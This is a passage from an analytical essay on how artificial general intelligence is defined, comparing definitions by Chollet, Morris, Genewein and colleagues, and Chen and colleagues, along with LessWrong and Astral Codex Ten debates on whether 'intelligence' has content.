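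Speed is also ambiguous. If a system already trained on accounts learns bookkeeping in an hour, and another that starts with nothing takes ten hours, the first is faster but may be the worse learner. Chollet's formula accounts for what a system already knows, but a plain measure of speed does not. Faster processors would also raise the score without any change in the program. The measure also needs a target accuracy, since one learner may reach 60% in an hour and stop there while another reaches 95% in ten.

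The term SAI omits the word "general", but the concept still includes much of the idea of generality. A machine that could learn to beat people at anything they do would have broader abilities than most definitions of AGI require.

### Setting a human level

Step 4 hardly needs the definition. As a commenter on the forum LessWrong put it, people are living proof that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. If a machine can reproduce everything relevant that brains do, it can have human-level intelligence too. Those who think cognition is not computation, such as Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, would reject the premise that a machine can do this, and the learning-plus-decision definition gives them no reason to change their minds. Going beyond the human level is a smaller step, because a developer can run a program faster or copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.

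Genewein and colleagues think the harder question, where the human level lies, doesn't need an exact answer. They put AGI at roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them. They want a large gap between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) so that they can discuss how one might lead to the other. They imagine ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

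Those experts may use only the technology of 2010, because any human standard rises as people's tools improve. Without this restriction, people could in principle match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

Rough boundaries like this are acceptable for comparing things that are far apart, but less helpful for cases near the boundary. Geographers can compare hills and mountains without agreeing on the height that separates them. By definition, half of all people fall below the median on any given task, so people on average reach it on only half the tasks. If "most" means more than half, about half of humanity might fail to qualify. Genewein and colleagues' more concrete version is therefore stricter than their description of an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human.

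They also recognise that real systems can be far above people at some tasks and far below at others, a difference that a single scale hides. The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues separate depth of performance from breadth, so a superb chess program can't make up for its narrowness by playing even better. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scheme put the language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that matches most earlier uses of the term and that Genewein and colleagues simply call "AGI".

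The scheme is an improvement because it replaces one yes-or-no question with two questions of degree. It still needs a list of tasks, and its placement of particular models is now out of date.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, that language models already qualify as AGI. They use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four worked on the article, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working, or superhuman abilities.

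Chen and colleagues then consider three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a March 2025 test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that models meet the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

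Demanding no more of a machine than of a person is reasonable, and it avoids the problem with the median. But their evidence doesn't quite match their definition. Olympiad medals show a system's peak ability, while "almost all cognitive tasks" describes breadth. Peak ability is a good guide to breadth in people, but it has been a poor one in AI models, as the models' mistakes at counting coffee mugs showed.

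The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and weak evidence in a machine. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after hearing that the shop also stocks good imitations. Maudlin was mainly arguing that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and he relied on the thought experiment of a giant lookup table, which has well-known limits. His point about evidence is useful even to people who care only about behaviour, because knowing how a system learned should affect our predictions of how it will behave on untried tasks.

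Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition seems to shift. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, they reply that requiring a body is biased towards humans. They could repair the definition by excluding physical tasks, but they would then be choosing which tasks count, as everyone else has had to.

Two of their replies matter more for the learning-plus-decision definition. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi, as a source of correct answers to questions, would count as intelligent. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. These replies drop most of both parts of the definition, because an oracle need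 not weigh the consequences of its actions and efficient learning no longer counts. The definition doesn't require a model to set its own goals, since AIXI also gets its goals from outside. But someone who accepts the definition would want to know how well a model learns from experience and acts on what it has learned, and medals are little evidence of either.

Chen and colleagues also mention the view that not even people have general intelligence. They call it coherent and interesting but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is a weak reason, since LeCun, one of the best-known figures in the field, holds this view.

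### Whether more evidence could settle the matter

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests how much the verdict on AGI depends on the definition. It assesses the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, applying six approaches to the same evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim holds under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, a psychological profile or efficiency of learning. An economic definition gives no answer without evidence about whether AI can replace workers, and the sixth approach does not give a yes-or-no answer.

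The paper compares this with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. Competent people keep disputing these concepts, which often come from politics, art or morality, because the words for them both describe and praise. "Intelligence" has several of the same features. The word is a compliment, the thing it describes has many parts, and people on each side know that others use the word differently. If the comparison holds, better models won't by themselves end the argument about AGI.

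The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that the rivals all accept a common example. But Chen and colleagues treat people as the model case of general intelligence, while LeCun doesn't think people have it. Without a common example, a simpler explanation is that people are using one word for several things. Many of the disputes would then end if everyone said which one they meant, such as "Competent AGI on Morris's levels" or "AGI by OpenAI's definition".

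People would still disagree about what should follow from a machine's abilities, and test scores could not settle that disagreement. Whoever controls the accepted definition can decide when to announce that AGI has arrived, and the announcement could affect company valuations, regulation and rights under contracts.

Evidence can still narrow the dispute, because the definitions disagree only about systems between two extremes. A pocket calculator meets none of the definitions, while a single system that could quickly learn any job and then do it better than the experts would meet nearly everyone's.

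### What people lose by dropping the word

LessWrong users had argued years earlier over whether "intelligence" means anything much. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the user XiXiDu proposed deleting the word from a sentence to see if anything changes. In one of his examples, an AI takes over the world by using "its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology". Without the word, the AI takes over the world "by inventing nanotechnology", which XiXiDu thought was just as informative. He also suggested replacing "intelligence" with "magic", and argued that the result would explain as much.

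Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or lazy rivals, even though it doesn't explain the cheetah's muscles. Saying that a general won his battles because he was intelligent similarly rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Another commenter pointed out that XiXiDu's deletion works only because the sentence already names the plan. If the AI is going to succeed by doing something nobody can foresee, removing "intelligence" removes the reason to expect success.

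Alexander is right that the word has content, though it can be hard to show that it applies. Another commenter imagined a general who wins four even battles in a row. Suppose a brilliant general would always win such battles and an ordinary one would win half. An ordinary general then has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. If half of all generals are brilliant, there is a 94% chance that this one is. If only one in 100 is brilliant, the chance is 14%. Even then, the victories might show only a talent for tactics. Calling the general intelligent means predicting success at other things too, which is a riskier claim and can be tested.

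In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu accepted that the word "intelligence" explains something but said that it doesn't let anyone estimate how large or how likely an AI's advantage would be. He compared it to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which the writers put wherever they needed a solution, leaving consultants to fill in the jargon later. The comparison is unfair because "intelligence" has some predictive value, but the narrower complaint is correct. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so we can't use it to estimate an AI's advantage the way we can use a cheetah's top speed to estimate roughly how far ahead it will finish.

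The learning-plus-decision definition makes the claim that "the AI will win because it is intelligent" a little easier to test. If the claim means that the AI predicts the results of its actions better and chooses among them better, one can check its predictions and choices separately. The size of its advantage would still depend on the task.

In *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, posted on LessWrong in October 2019, the user George3d6 doubted that artificial general intelligences would help the world much. He argued that the world already had 7,714,576,923 general intelligences in its people, many of whom would work for less than $2 an hour, and that few people think a shortage of humans is the world's main problem. He argued that progress depends more on tools and materials, and that a Max Planck born in the Stone Age could not have discovered quantum mechanics.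 He also thought that nobody could define superhuman intelligence, because people roughly agree about who is of average intelligence but not about who is the most intelligent.

A commenter replied that AIXI, which makes no reference to people, already provided a definition. George3d6 answered that a definition nobody can use to build an intelligent agent isn't really a definition. The commenter objected that this would rule out much of engineering, which relies on approximations to calculations that nobody could complete, and pointed out that a rough version of AIXI already worked.

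The commenter is right on the narrow point that people can define something without being able to build it. But AIXI specifies only the top of a scale, and even that depends on the choice of programming language. It doesn't specify where people fall on that scale, so it can't define human-level AGI. George3d6's own examples are more useful for defining it, but they also weaken his argument, because if people are general intelligences, there are billions of clear cases of general intelligence.

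His claim that AGI would be useless doesn't follow from its being human-like. Genewein and colleagues point out that software can read several books in seconds, and that one AI run has already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. They agree with him that experiments and construction take time however clever the planner is. These bottlenecks limit how much AGI could achieve, but they don't affect whether the term makes sense.

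In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. The boxer Mike Tyson, for example, is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, boxing, wrestling and gripping. One can say this without believing in an essence of strength, and there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. He also argues that the abilities grouped under intelligence correlate about as closely as those grouped under strength. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, while the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76.

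Correlations between people can't show that any one system is general, so Alexander's evidence from AI is more relevant. He says that for years experts expected progress to come from building knowledge of language or vision into programs by hand. OpenAI instead trained larger networks on more data, and the results improved across many subjects at once. This supports the move from step 2 to step 3 better than any point about Bayes' rule, because it shows a real learning method working in many subjects without a separate theory of each.

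The training data covered all those subjects, so the results don't show how much learning one subject helps with another. Genewein and colleagues add that more computing alone fails in nearly all realistic problems, and that the gains came largely from searching more efficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Alexander's lesson about hand-built knowledge but still think a system does better by concentrating on one subject. Both views could be right, since a general method can produce specialised systems.

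The comparison with strength also suggests a flaw in step 5. "Stronger" is a useful word even though no exact amount of strength makes a person strong. A fire service that needs strong recruits can set a test without a theory of strength, such as carrying a certain weight up a ladder within a certain time, and defend that test by what firefighters have to do. Similarly, people can use "AGI" in ordinary talk about more and less general systems, but a law or contract that depends on the term would need to specify the tasks, the level of performance and the resources allowed.
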